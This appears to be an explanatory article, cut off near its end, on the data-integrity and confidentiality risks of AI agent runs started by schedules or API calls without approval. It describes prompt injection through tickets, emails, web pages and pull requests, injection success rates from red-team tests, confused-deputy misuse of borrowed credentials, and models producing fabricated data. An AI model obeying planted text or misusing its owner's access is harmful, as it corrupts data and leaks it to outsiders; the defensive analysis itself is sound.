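# AI agent runs started by a schedule or an API call without approval: risks to data integrity and confidentiality

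## What a scheduled or API-triggered agent run is

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It can search a mailbox, run a command, change a row in a database or post a message. Many people use agents in a chat window, where they type a request and watch the agent work. Since early 2026, several software companies have also offered agents that start with no user present. A schedule, another program or an incoming message starts these agents, and they follow instructions that someone saved days or months earlier.

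A run is one execution of an agent, from its trigger to its last action. The trigger can be a schedule, an API call (a request that one program sends to another) or an event such as a new email. A run is unattended when nobody is watching it as it happens. An unattended run that writes to a database can damage the integrity of an organisation's data. Integrity means that data are correct and complete and have changed only in authorised ways. A run that sends out reports can also breach confidentiality, which requires that data reach only the people and programs entitled to see them.

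A hypothetical company runs an agent once an hour to read new support tickets. Each run updates up to 50 rows of the customer table, for instance to mark an account as likely to cancel, for a maximum of 1,200 row changes a day. The agent posts a summary to a chat channel of 200 people and serves the same result to Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients. MCP is a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server offers the tools or data, and an MCP client is the part of an AI application that connects to the server and receives its results.

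The company and its numbers are fictional, but the job is ordinary. OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) lists a new helpdesk ticket and a high-priority support ticket among its suggested triggers. In August 2026, Enterpret, which sells customer-feedback analysis software, offered a scheduled agent that looks for accounts at rising risk and updates their records in the customer database.

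### One run, from trigger to log

The ticket run starts when its schedule comes due. Several products accept the schedule as a cron expression, a short line of text that sets the minutes, hours and days. Some also limit how often runs can start. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rejects any schedule for its cloud tasks that would start more than one run an hour.

With an API trigger, the task has its own web address, and any program with the right token can start a run by sending a request there. According to OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs*, as of August 2026, the service queues the run and immediately confirms that it accepted the request. The calling program can then check the run's status, such as "completed" or "failed", but it does not receive the agent's answer that way.

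Next the agent receives its saved prompt, which contains the instructions for every run. In the example, the prompt would explain which tickets to read, which columns to change and what to include in the summary. Anthropic advises owners to make the prompt self-contained and explicit about what success looks like, since no one is available to answer the agent's questions during a run.

Run approval is a person's permission for one particular run to start, and action approval is a person's permission for one particular action within a run. The 3 a.m. ticket run has neither. Somebody wrote its saved prompt and switched the task on, but that doesn't approve any particular run or action. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its November 2026 documentation, where the agent treats the saved prompt as its assignment but cannot take it as consent for actions during the run.

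The run then uses its standing access, which is the set of credentials and permissions that the owner granted once and that every later run can use. Much of this access comes through connectors, which are configured links that let an agent read from or write to outside services. Many connectors use MCP. The ticket agent needs connectors for the ticket system, the database and the chat service, but it may well have others. Anthropic attaches all of the owner's connectors to a new task by default, and the agent can write through them as well as read. If the owner has also connected a mailbox and doesn't remove it from the task, the hourly run can use the mailbox too. A single connector can also give broad access. As of October 2026, connecting an MCP server in Cursor's *Automations* gives the agent every tool on that server.

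The agent then reads the tickets, which strangers wrote and which may contain a prompt injection. This is text placed in content the agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Anyone who can open a ticket with the invented company can plant such text. The model receives both the saved prompt and the tickets as text and has to determine which one has authority. An API call can also carry free text into a run, and Anthropic labels that text as untrusted data before the agent sees it.

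The run then loops. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, ordinary software carries out the call, and the result goes back to the model, which picks again. Some calls only read data, such as a customer's subscription. Others, called writes, change something outside the run. A write may have to pass a gate, which is any check by a person or a program that can stop an action before it takes effect, or it may go through without one.

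When a run finishes, its results go automatically to one or more delivery channels. Postman's *Use Agent Automations*, documentation for a beta feature in a toolkit for building APIs, describes two channels, a message in Slack (the workplace chat service) and a comment on the pull request (a proposed code change) that started the run. nao's *Automations*, which describes a feature of a data-analysis agent, lists email, Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. In both products, the agent finishes its work and its output is sent without anyone opening a chat window. The ticket example adds a use of MCP to this pattern. In nao and Cursor, MCP gives the agent tools, but the invented company also uses it to pass the agent's results to other applications.

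Vendors also differ in what they log and what they count as success. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists the start and end of each run, every connector call and every use of the agent's memory among the events that a customer can export. Anthropic keeps each run as a session that the owner can read. Its list of past runs also shows an outcome, but "succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure. Blocked network requests and unfinished work appear in the transcript. nao marks a run as failed if the agent hit an error or did not call an expected delivery tool. Under either definition, a ticket run that wrote 50 wrong rows and then posted its summary could count as a success.

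### How this differs from a cron job

Cron is a long-established program on Unix-like computers that starts commands at set times. Like a scheduled agent, a cron job can run every hour, use a stored database password, change 50 rows and send an email with nobody watching. Organisations have used such jobs for decades, so it is reasonable to ask what risks an agent adds.

An agent chooses its actions during the run, whereas a programmer writes the steps of a cron job in advance, and a colleague can read them before the job runs. A script that counts tickets by category does so whatever the tickets contain. OpenAI's introductory guide *Workspace agents* (2026) describes the same contrast. A traditional workflow follows the same path each time unless someone changes its logic, while an agent uses a model to interpret the context and adjusts its path as it goes.

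A cron job that runs a script with a bad condition can ruin a table as thoroughly as any agent, and careless code can let hostile input do things the programmer never intended. But those mistakes are in the script, where a reviewer has a chance of finding them. An agent's saved prompt and permissions set only the outer limits of what it does. Its actions within those limits depend partly on the tickets it reads in that run, which no reviewer has seen.

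### Four arrangements that people confuse

"Autonomous" can describe quite different arrangements. They are easiest to tell apart by following one action, the agent's attempt to mark a customer's account as likely to cancel.

In a supervised session, a support manager asks the agent to go through the tickets and watches it work. She can refuse the change to the account or interrupt the agent when it goes wrong. A saved task can run this way too, because Anthropic lets the owner start a run by hand and follow it live, so the same task might be supervised on Tuesday afternoon and unattended that night. Unlike a cron job, which follows its script even when someone starts it by hand, the model chooses each step during the run, and the manager is there when it does.

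An unattended run that stops and waits gets as far as the account, asks for permission and halts until somebody answers. Anthropic described this behaviour in November 2026 for tasks that run on the user's own computer. OpenAI's workspace agents, which are shared agents for company use, also ask before writing unless their builder decides otherwise, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. A cron job doesn't ask for permission, because its programmer decided what it may do when writing the code. An agent run that starts at 3 a.m. and needs permission may still be waiting at 9 a.m. To avoid these stalls on local tasks, Anthropic suggests a trial run in which the owner selects "always allow" for each prompt. Later runs then skip most of the prompts and the pauses for approval that come with them.

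In an unattended run with automatic gates, a program rather than a person allows or refuses the change. *Automations*, OpenAI's May 2026 documentation for scheduled work in its coding agent Codex, describes runs that use an approval setting of "never" where company policy permits, so nobody is asked to approve anything. The agent's commands are instead restricted by a sandbox. In one mode, the agent can edit files in its project folder, but calls that would change files elsewhere or use the network fail by default. Builders of OpenAI's workspace agents can write narrower rules, such as one that permits email only to addresses at a single domain. Cron jobs also have gates, such as database permissions, but those check operations that a programmer chose in advance, while an agent's gates must handle proposed actions that nobody specified beforehand.

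In an unattended run with no gate, the account changes as soon as the agent makes the call. Codex comes close to this with full access switched on, which lets the agent change files, run commands and use the network without asking. A workspace agent can run this way for a given app if its builder sets writes to "Never ask" and no other limit applies. This arrangement looks the most like cron, since a clock starts the run and nothing interrupts it, but its safety differs the most from cron's because nobody has reviewed the actions, either as code or as proposals.

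Product descriptions do not always make clear whether a person or a program checks an agent's actions during a run. *How scheduled tasks works*, a guide from CustomGPT.ai, describes a run that goes from start to finish without pausing, so the agent does not wait for a person. A program could still check its actions along the way.

### Scheduled agents become a standard feature

Developers were running agents on schedules before vendors sold the feature. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), the launch post of 14 April, notes that users of its coding agent had until then managed the cron jobs and surrounding infrastructure themselves. *Automations*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, had come out on 5 March, and OpenAI published its guide to workspace agents on 22 April. By the summer the feature had reached data companies. The database company Snowflake planned to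 switch on scheduled agent reports across all customer accounts between 3 and 5 August, and its *CoCo automations in CLI and Snowsight (Preview)* describes agent tasks that the system stores in the user's own database.

| Product and date of description | What starts a run | Where results can go | Who or what approves a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cloud scheduled tasks, 12 November 2026 | Schedule, API call, GitHub event | Connected services, proposed code changes | Usually a classifier, sometimes a person |
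| OpenAI workspace agents, 22 November 2026 | Schedule, API call, Slack message | Slack, connected apps | A person by default; the builder can turn this off |
| Cursor Automations, 29 October 2026 | Schedule, API call, events from GitHub, Slack and other services | Slack, comments on code, proposed code changes | No general approval setting on the page |
| nao Automations, 23 November 2026 | Schedule, API call | Email, Slack, GitHub | No approval setting on the page |

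The last column can change within months, as it did at Anthropic. The company called its cloud feature scheduled tasks in early April 2026, renamed it routines that month and had gone back to scheduled tasks by November. The rules also changed. According to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, as of 24 April, there were "no approval prompts during a run", and in late May Anthropic still listed cloud runs as having none. These runs did have other limits. By default, the agent could push code only to branches whose names began with a set prefix, and a network policy restricted which sites it could reach. The main documented limit on connectors was the owner's choice of which ones to leave attached.

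By 12 November, Anthropic described a different arrangement. A new cloud run normally starts in a mode where a classifier, a separate model, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person. The run can still stop for an answer, for example when an action matches a rule that requires a question or when the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent. The agent still uses the set branch prefix by default, but the saved prompt can now direct it to another branch, and an owner who wants a firm restriction has to set it on GitHub.

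These pages date Anthropic's wording, but the behaviour may have changed before the November text. If an organisation has turned the classifier mode off, or the chosen model does not support it, a run keeps the permission mode it had at launch.

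## Why a compromise spreads further when nobody approves the run

An outsider's text can take over a supervised session as well as an unattended run. The argument that it does more damage in an unattended run has five premises:

1. Outsiders can place text where the run will read it.
2. The model sometimes obeys that text.
3. The run has enough access to do harm.
4. Nobody gets a chance to refuse before an action takes effect.
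5. The run repeats until someone notices.

If all five premises hold, one planted instruction can cause many harmful actions before anyone sees the first. But each premise is true of only some scheduled tasks, so the argument doesn't apply to every unattended run.

### Whether outsiders can steer the run

Anyone who can open a ticket can give the fictional company's hourly agent text to read. The same is true of agents that read incoming email, public bug reports or web pages. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports prompt injection through web pages observed in practice.

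A schedule makes the attacker's timing easier. In a chat session, the planted text has to reach the model while the victim is working. Levi (2026) points out in *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents*, an analysis for a security vendor, that a scheduled run reads new outside content from predictable places at predictable times. If the run reads tickets every hour, an attacker who plants text in one waits an hour at most. Levi rates a nightly summary of an internal dashboard as low risk, however, because outsiders can't write to the dashboard and the run only posts one message.

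Models sometimes obey planted text. In a public competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

Obedience is not the only way in, though. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe attacks that contain no instruction at all and only sway the agent's judgement. Their example is a paper that praises itself and so gets a better score from an agent that reviews papers. They write the agent's decision as J(q, d), where q is the user's request and d is the outside data, and they require that

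J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for any added text δ that has no bearing on the correct answer. A ticket agent fails this test if angry but irrelevant language makes it mark a healthy account as likely to cancel. An outsider can also simply lie in a ticket about plans to leave, which is relevant text and so falls outside the formula. Tests of prompt injection usually count planted instructions that the agent carried out, so their success rates leave out most harm of this kind.

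How much harm a steered run can do depends on its access, and Levi describes why that access tends to grow. An unattended run can't ask for a permission it lacks, so it fails, and its owner adds the permission to stop the failures. Every later run then has that permission, including any that goes wrong.

### How often injections succeed

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's safety tests, gives the most detailed recent figures. One test used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that the testers had chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks tried to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking or destroying private data. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

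Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and the conditions were not equal. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. Gray Swan, the AI security company that built the test with Anthropic and others, now publishes its own results. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported some of Gray Swan's results for prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, prompt injection succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The choice of model can therefore matter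 more than anything else about the task.

Attackers who adapt do better than a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. Only 0.56% of all attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, the success rate fell to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell to 4.

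Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup, and repeated attempts raise the chance of getting caught. That chance is lower in an unattended run. If no one reads the logs, an attacker can fail 50 times in a row unnoticed.

Automatic safeguards can partly replace a person who would refuse a dangerous action. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios and broke 81 of them with the older Claude Opus 4.8. With both the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, they broke one. They broke none with Opus 5, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article cites OpenAI's earlier statement that such attacks may never be fully solved. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also describes the commonly used robustness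 tests as saturated by the company's latest models, so a score near zero may reflect an easy test as much as a safe agent.

### What repetition adds

Let p be the chance that an outsider's text compromises any one run. If runs are independent of one another, the chance of at least one compromise in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If we assume p is 0.5%, this gives a probability of about 14% over a month of daily runs (30 runs) and 97% over a month of hourly runs (720 runs). The hourly task passes 50% after 139 runs, or less than six days.

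The published success rates assume that an attack is present, so they are not values of p. For an ordinary task, p is the chance that a run encounters an attack multiplied by the chance that the attack works. At GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1%, p would be 0.5% only if about one run in six encountered an attack. That is frequent for most mailboxes, but not for a public ticket form that someone is targeting.

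An attack that rarely succeeds can still compromise an agent over many runs. Zero successes in 1,290 browser attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.23%, using the usual 95% bound for independent attempts. If a run met such an attack every hour, that rate would give an 81% chance of at least one compromise in a month, though the true rate could be far lower.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating a run raises the chance of a compromise only if the same payload sometimes works and sometimes fails against a given agent, or if the attacker keeps trying new payloads. If a payload always fails, 720 runs are no more dangerous than one, and if it always works, the first run is already compromised.

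Tests that allow many attempts show how far the attempts are from being independent. Two of these tests used older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic has since retired, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

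| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | If attempts were independent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, retired benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | Almost 100% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% | Anthropic |
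| Claude Opus 5, coding, adaptive attacker | 0.56% (average) | 13 of 40 scenarios at 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |

More attempts help the attacker in every row, but by less than the formula predicts. One reason is that the agent is much easier to compromise in some situations than in others. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 tasks in a graphical interface, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, which is about 15 attempts. All of them were in a single task, so the success rate was about 7.5% for that task and zero for the other 13. At 7.5%, an hourly run that met an attack every time would have an 85% chance of a compromise within a day. An owner who knows only the average can't tell whether their own task is this vulnerable.

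Another reason is that many attacks are the same attack in different words. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools. The version trained on 7,132 attacks from the first tool fell to new attacks in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with up to 11 for the version trained on 4,282 attacks from the second. The researchers think this is partly because the first tool tended to reuse a trick once it had worked. If they are right, an agent that resists one version of an attack will probably resist many others, and an attacker's later attempts may add little. The experiment was small, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them.

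The same planted text can also work every time. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney), from the security company Forcepoint, describes a laboratory test of an email summariser with no safeguards. As the title indicates, the attack succeeded on every run. However, an unguarded agent is an easy target, and Forcepoint sells protection against such attacks.

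The ticket agent also differs from a test bench in that it reads only new tickets, so a payload gets one chance to work unless the attacker files another ticket. Filing another takes almost no effort if the form is public. When an agent rereads the same web page every hour, the same text gets another chance each time without further effort from the attacker.

### What the detection delay adds

Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and someone noticing it. Suppose a payload works in every run of the hourly ticket agent, and nobody notices for three days. The agent runs 72 times in that period and can change 50 rows each time, so it can alter 3,600 rows. In a supervised session, a manager who noticed the first bad batch would limit the damage to 50 rows. A daily task with the same three-day delay could alter 150, so much of the damage comes from how often the agent runs.

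The 3,600 figure assumes that every run is compromised, while the earlier 97% assumes that each run has a small, independent chance of compromise, so an owner shouldn't combine them. Suppose that 0.5% of runs go wrong on average. If the failures are independent, three days of hourly runs have a 30% chance of including at least one bad run, and usually there is only one, with 50 wrong rows. If one payload in 200 works every time and the rest never work, the chance of any damage is only 0.5%, but the damage is 3,600 rows. Both cases average 18 wrong rows, but the first happens more often and a routine correction could fix it, while the second may require restoring a table from a backup. A payload that succeeds only once can also cause this larger kind of damage if the compromise survives in the agent's memory.

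Three days is an assumption, and the real delay depends on how visible the damage is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the competition, stresses that users tend to see only an agent's final response. An attack can do harm without leaving a trace in that response. For the ticket agent, the final response is a summary in a busy chat channel. Levi adds that people often skim such reports and trust them because they were right every previous morning. A wrong row might go unnoticed until a salesperson calls a customer who never meant to cancel.

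An agent's honest mistakes spread along the same path as an attack. Anthropic reports that people who tried Opus 5 before its release noticed overconfident claims and fabricated data. A user may catch an invented figure in a chat, but in the ticket run it goes into the customer table and the summary. Honest mistakes may also repeat more reliably than attacks. If the saved prompt is ambiguous about which customers count as likely to cancel, the agent can misread it much the same way every hour, and the 3,600-row calculation then applies even without injected text. Limiting access and detecting problems faster reduce the damage from both mistakes and attacks, while better resistance to prompt injection helps only with attacks.

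### Three objections

Much of the risk of unapproved agent runs also applies to ordinary automation. A faulty cron job repeats its error until someone notices, and it too can ruin 3,600 rows in three days. But outsiders can influence an agent through the text it is meant to read, whereas they need a flaw in a script to change what it does.

That difference also affects how much access is sensible. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a March 2026 account of the security design for its agent workflows, explains that all steps of an ordinary workflow on its automation service share the same access by default. This is convenient for predictable scripts, but if one of the steps is a "buggy or prompt-injected" agent, as GitHub puts it, a single failure can reach much further. An organisation that replaces a script with an agent and keeps the old permissions has therefore taken on more risk, even though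 the schedule and the task are the same.

A more serious objection is that a scheduled task has a fixed configuration, so people can review and restrict its prompt, tools, credentials, sources, destinations and schedule before it runs. In a live session, the user decides what to do as they go, and may paste in an unknown document or connect another service halfway through. Levi considers scheduled agents dangerous, but he accepts that they have this advantage and bases his method of assessing them on it.

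Restricting an unattended agent's access can make it safer than a supervised one. Suppose a reviewer disconnects the ticket agent's mailbox and gives it a database account that can change only the "likely to cancel" column, in at most 50 rows per run. The worst run can then set 50 wrong marks, and no injected text can make the agent delete a customer or send an email. A support manager who works through the same tickets in a live session, with every connector attached, has no such limit. If she misses a harmful action, that one session could do more damage than the restricted agent could in a week. Unattended runs are therefore not always more dangerous, but with the same access and the same input, a compromise is likely to go further when nobody is there to refuse.

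Review has limits even for a well-restricted task. As Levi notes, the configuration can name a mailbox but can't include the messages that will arrive there tonight. A reviewer can work out everything the ticket agent could do but not which accounts it will mark at 3 a.m., and the configuration allows it to mark the wrong ones. Levi also describes tasks that fetch their instructions from a wiki page or shared document at the start of each run. Anyone who can edit that source can change every later run without touching what the reviewer approved. Review is good at limiting the damage from one run, but it does much less to lower the chance that hostile text sways the model, and it does nothing by itself to shorten the detection delay.

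Even an inattentive approver can reduce harm that repeats. This weakens the last objection, that supervised users often approve harmful actions, particularly when they see many requests. Suppose a manager has to approve each batch of 50 rows, recognises a harmful batch only 10% of the time and stops the task when she does. If her chances are independent from one batch to the next, she approves nine bad batches on average before she stops one. That is 450 wrong rows, compared with 3,600 with no approver and a three-day delay. The chance that she would approve all 72 batches that make up those 3,600 rows is about 0.05%.

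But the manager's reviews may not be independent of each other, just as the attacks may not be. If the first bad batch looks normal to her, the next probably will too, and if she clicks "approve" out of habit, she may do it 72 times. Approval then adds delay without adding protection. Hourly tasks also don't leave time for it. A month of them would need 720 decisions, some of them at night, and a company that could spare someone to make them would have less reason to schedule the agent.

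## Who can start a run and whose access it uses

When nobody approves individual runs, an organisation has to decide in advance who can start a run, supply its input, change its instructions and lend it access. In the fictional company, a schedule starts the ticket agent, customers write the tickets it reads, a support manager maintains its saved prompt, and a database engineer has connected it to the customer table with her own account. Of these people, only the engineer has permission to change the table.

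People who can't write to the table themselves can still change it through the agent. The manager can rewrite the prompt so that the agent marks every account as likely to cancel. A customer can try to do the same by planting text for the agent to read. If the company lets the sales team start extra runs, a salesperson can make the agent write to the table whenever he chooses. A company that checks only who has the database password will overlook all three.

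### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks the program's legitimate access induces it to use that access for them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, which translated users' code into runnable programs, had permission to write in its own directory to record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

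Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user's and its own, with no way to specify to the operating system which one applied to a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would have missed other sensitive files, and blocking the whole directory would have rejected legitimate requests. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file. Ordinary users had no capability for the billing file, so the compiler could not have overwritten it on their behalf.

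Agents make the problem harder because requests and data reach the model together as text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only authorised reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify which program is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

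Not every definition covers that case. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes R for the set of permitted pairs of user and resource, and defines a confused deputy by two conditions:

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

Here s_user is the authenticated user who initiated the task. In the paper's example, an employee asks the agent for everyone's salary, which is in a personnel database that the agent can open but he can't. This definition fits a scheduled run poorly. The owner has access to the customer table, so if she counts as the user who initiated the task, an attack through a stranger's planted ticket doesn't meet the first condition. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any agent that an attacker manipulates through injected content into misusing its legitimate authority. The broader definition is more useful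 for unattended runs, since the person who started the run is often not the person whose text prompted an action.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) inspected the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are common tools for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the agent may use the specific values in a call, such as an account number. In a test against a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the harmful call into the test, so the result shows what happens once a model makes such a call, not how often models make one. A ticket agent built this way could update the customer table without any check that the ticket justified changing that customer's record.

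### How three products divide the powers

Each of Anthropic's cloud tasks that accepts API calls has its own token, a secret that the calling program sends with its request. According to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*, the token can start only that task and gives no read access. The caller can attach up to 65,536 characters of text. This text carries a label that marks it as untrusted and includes an instruction for the model not to follow commands in the text unless the saved prompt directs it to.

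The wording of the saved prompt therefore determines how much control a caller has over the run. If it tells the agent to investigate the alert described in the text, the caller chooses what the agent investigates. If it tells the agent to do whatever the text requests, the caller can in effect rewrite the instructions for that run. Even a careful prompt leaves some risk, because the label is only text that the model has to interpret correctly.

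An Anthropic task always runs with its owner's access, which by default includes all of her connectors, and the agent's actions appear as hers. Commits carry her GitHub username, and Slack messages come from her linked account. Teammates can't edit the task's prompt because the task isn't shared with them, but they may read a message from the agent and believe she wrote it.

In Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool for building company agents, the person who builds an agent is called its maker. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, as of May 2026, event triggers can use only the maker's credentials. For the agent to run without a user, every action that requires a login must also use the maker's credentials. Microsoft warns that people who use a published agent might reach data or take actions through the maker's access. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes a warning that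 makers see before they publish. The trigger also sends the agent a message that can contain both the maker's instructions and data from the event, such as text written by the sender of an incoming email.

BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives an example of an agent that uses its maker's credentials to answer questions about a company's project tickets. If every Slack user can talk to the agent, so can guest contractors who have no access to the tickets. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management products, reports that Copilot Studio often selects the maker's credentials by default when someone sets up a tool.

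Microsoft has also announced an alternative in which each user enables a shared agent, which then works on that user's behalf. Ferreira reposts the notice in *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*, and Dynamics Communities' *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* lists the feature for 2026. In May, Microsoft's documentation still described the maker's credentials as the only option, so it is unclear how many customers, if any, have the alternative.

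In Redpanda's *Run an Agent on a Schedule*, a scheduled run uses the identity of whoever created its trigger. Only the creator can change the schedule or the message that starts each run. Other people with permission to edit the trigger can rename or pause it, but they can't restart it. These rules stop a colleague from writing a new message that runs with the creator's access. But anyone who can edit the agent can change its system prompt, model or MCP servers, and those changes affect every scheduled run, so a colleague can still add new instructions through the agent without changing the trigger. To prevent this, a company would have to restrict editing of the agent to people it trusts with the access of everyone who has scheduled it.

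| Product | Who can start a run | Who supplies input | Who can change the instructions | Whose access the run uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic scheduled tasks | The owner, anyone with the token, anyone who causes a matching GitHub event | Anyone with the token, authors of what the agent reads | The owner | The owner's |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Anyone who causes the chosen event | Whoever causes the event, authors of what the agent reads | The maker | The maker's |
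| Redpanda | The trigger's creator, through the schedule | Authors of what the agent reads | The creator, and anyone who can edit the agent | The creator's, without group permissions |

### A leaked trigger token

Suppose the ticket task runs on Anthropic's service and also accepts API calls, and an employee accidentally publishes its token. Whoever finds the token can start this task up to 30 times an hour, Anthropic's limit for a single task, but can't read the tickets or start a different task. At 50 rows per run, the daily maximum rises from 1,200 row changes to 36,000.

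The extra runs do little harm if there are no new tickets to process, but an attacker who can also file tickets can plant text in one, start a run immediately instead of waiting for the schedule, and try again with a new ticket two minutes later. If each run has a 0.5% chance of compromise, the total chance passes 50% after almost six days of hourly runs, but an attacker with the token can reach that point in less than five hours.

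The owner can delete or replace the token at any time, and the old one stops working immediately, but she has to learn of the leak first. Anthropic's documentation mentions no expiry date for the token and no API for managing tokens, so a company that wants to replace them regularly has to do it by hand. Legitimate callers can also cause unwanted runs. Every accepted request starts a new run, so a monitoring program that resends a request may start the same job twice.

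Some services let the caller choose whose access a run uses or how much it covers. In Omni's *Trigger AI Routine*, a program that uses an organisation-wide API key can name the user it acts as, so someone who stole such a key could apparently choose whose access to use. In Dotfile's *Trigger a routine*, a run covers the entire workspace unless the caller limits it to one case.

### A run started by an outsider's pull request

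Anyone can usually propose a change to a public code repository by opening a pull request, and an Anthropic task can start whenever somebody does. An outsider can therefore start a run that uses the owner's access and supply its input in a single action. If the pull request belongs to the first repository in the task's list, the run begins from the outsider's version of the code. Anthropic also lets the agent use skills, which are saved instructions for particular jobs, from the repository it copies. If the run takes those skills from the outsider's version, the outsider can also change the agent's instructions.

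Filters on the trigger can restore some control. Anthropic suggests one that starts a run only after a maintainer has put a certain label on the pull request. This is close to run approval, because someone who knows the project decides whether the agent should look at the request. However, the label stays on if the outsider later adds more code. Unless the owner limits the trigger to a single type of event, an update can start another run on code the maintainer never saw.

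GitHub's rules about who may change a branch also help, but less than they appear to, because GitHub applies them to the account that the owner connected. If the owner is an administrator who can bypass a rule, her agent's runs can bypass it too. A task that outsiders can start is therefore safer under an account with few privileges than under the most senior developer's account.

### An owner who has left

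When the database engineer resigns, the ticket agent may keep running with her access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that organisations have a clear policy for agents that keep running after the session in which a user authorised them. Such a policy can have the credentials expire, transfer them to someone else or require a new authorisation. Without a policy, the outcome depends on the product. Anthropic skips a task's runs when the task's GitHub connection is missing and turns the task off after 72 hours. Revoking the engineer's connection therefore stops the task, but closing only her email account may leave it running.

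On Redpanda, the engineer's colleagues could pause her trigger but not restart it. They would have to create a new one, which would run with its creator's access. Redpanda's scheduled runs don't include their creator's group memberships. If she could use the customer table only as a member of the support group, the run would fail, and Redpanda advises granting her the access by name. This keeps broad group permissions out of the run, but the grant remains after she leaves the group, so an administrator who removes her may believe that her access has ended while her agent still uses it.

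A run may also be under way when the person whose access it uses loses that access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which is about long chains of agents, argues that a change of permissions must interrupt running agents, because a check at the start of a task will miss it. This matters less for short scheduled jobs than for an agent that works through the night, which could act on withdrawn permissions for hours. Redpanda stops waiting for a scheduled run after 14 minutes and records it as failed, so a check before each run would catch most of the problem there.

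### Remedies and their costs

An agent with its own identity no longer borrows a person's account. Logs can then list its actions under its own name, so nobody mistakes them for that person's. Microsoft now offers such identities through a general product, Entra Agent ID. New agent identities start with limited permissions, and administrators can add access to particular resources. Each agent has a human sponsor, and the sponsorship can transfer automatically when that person changes jobs or leaves.

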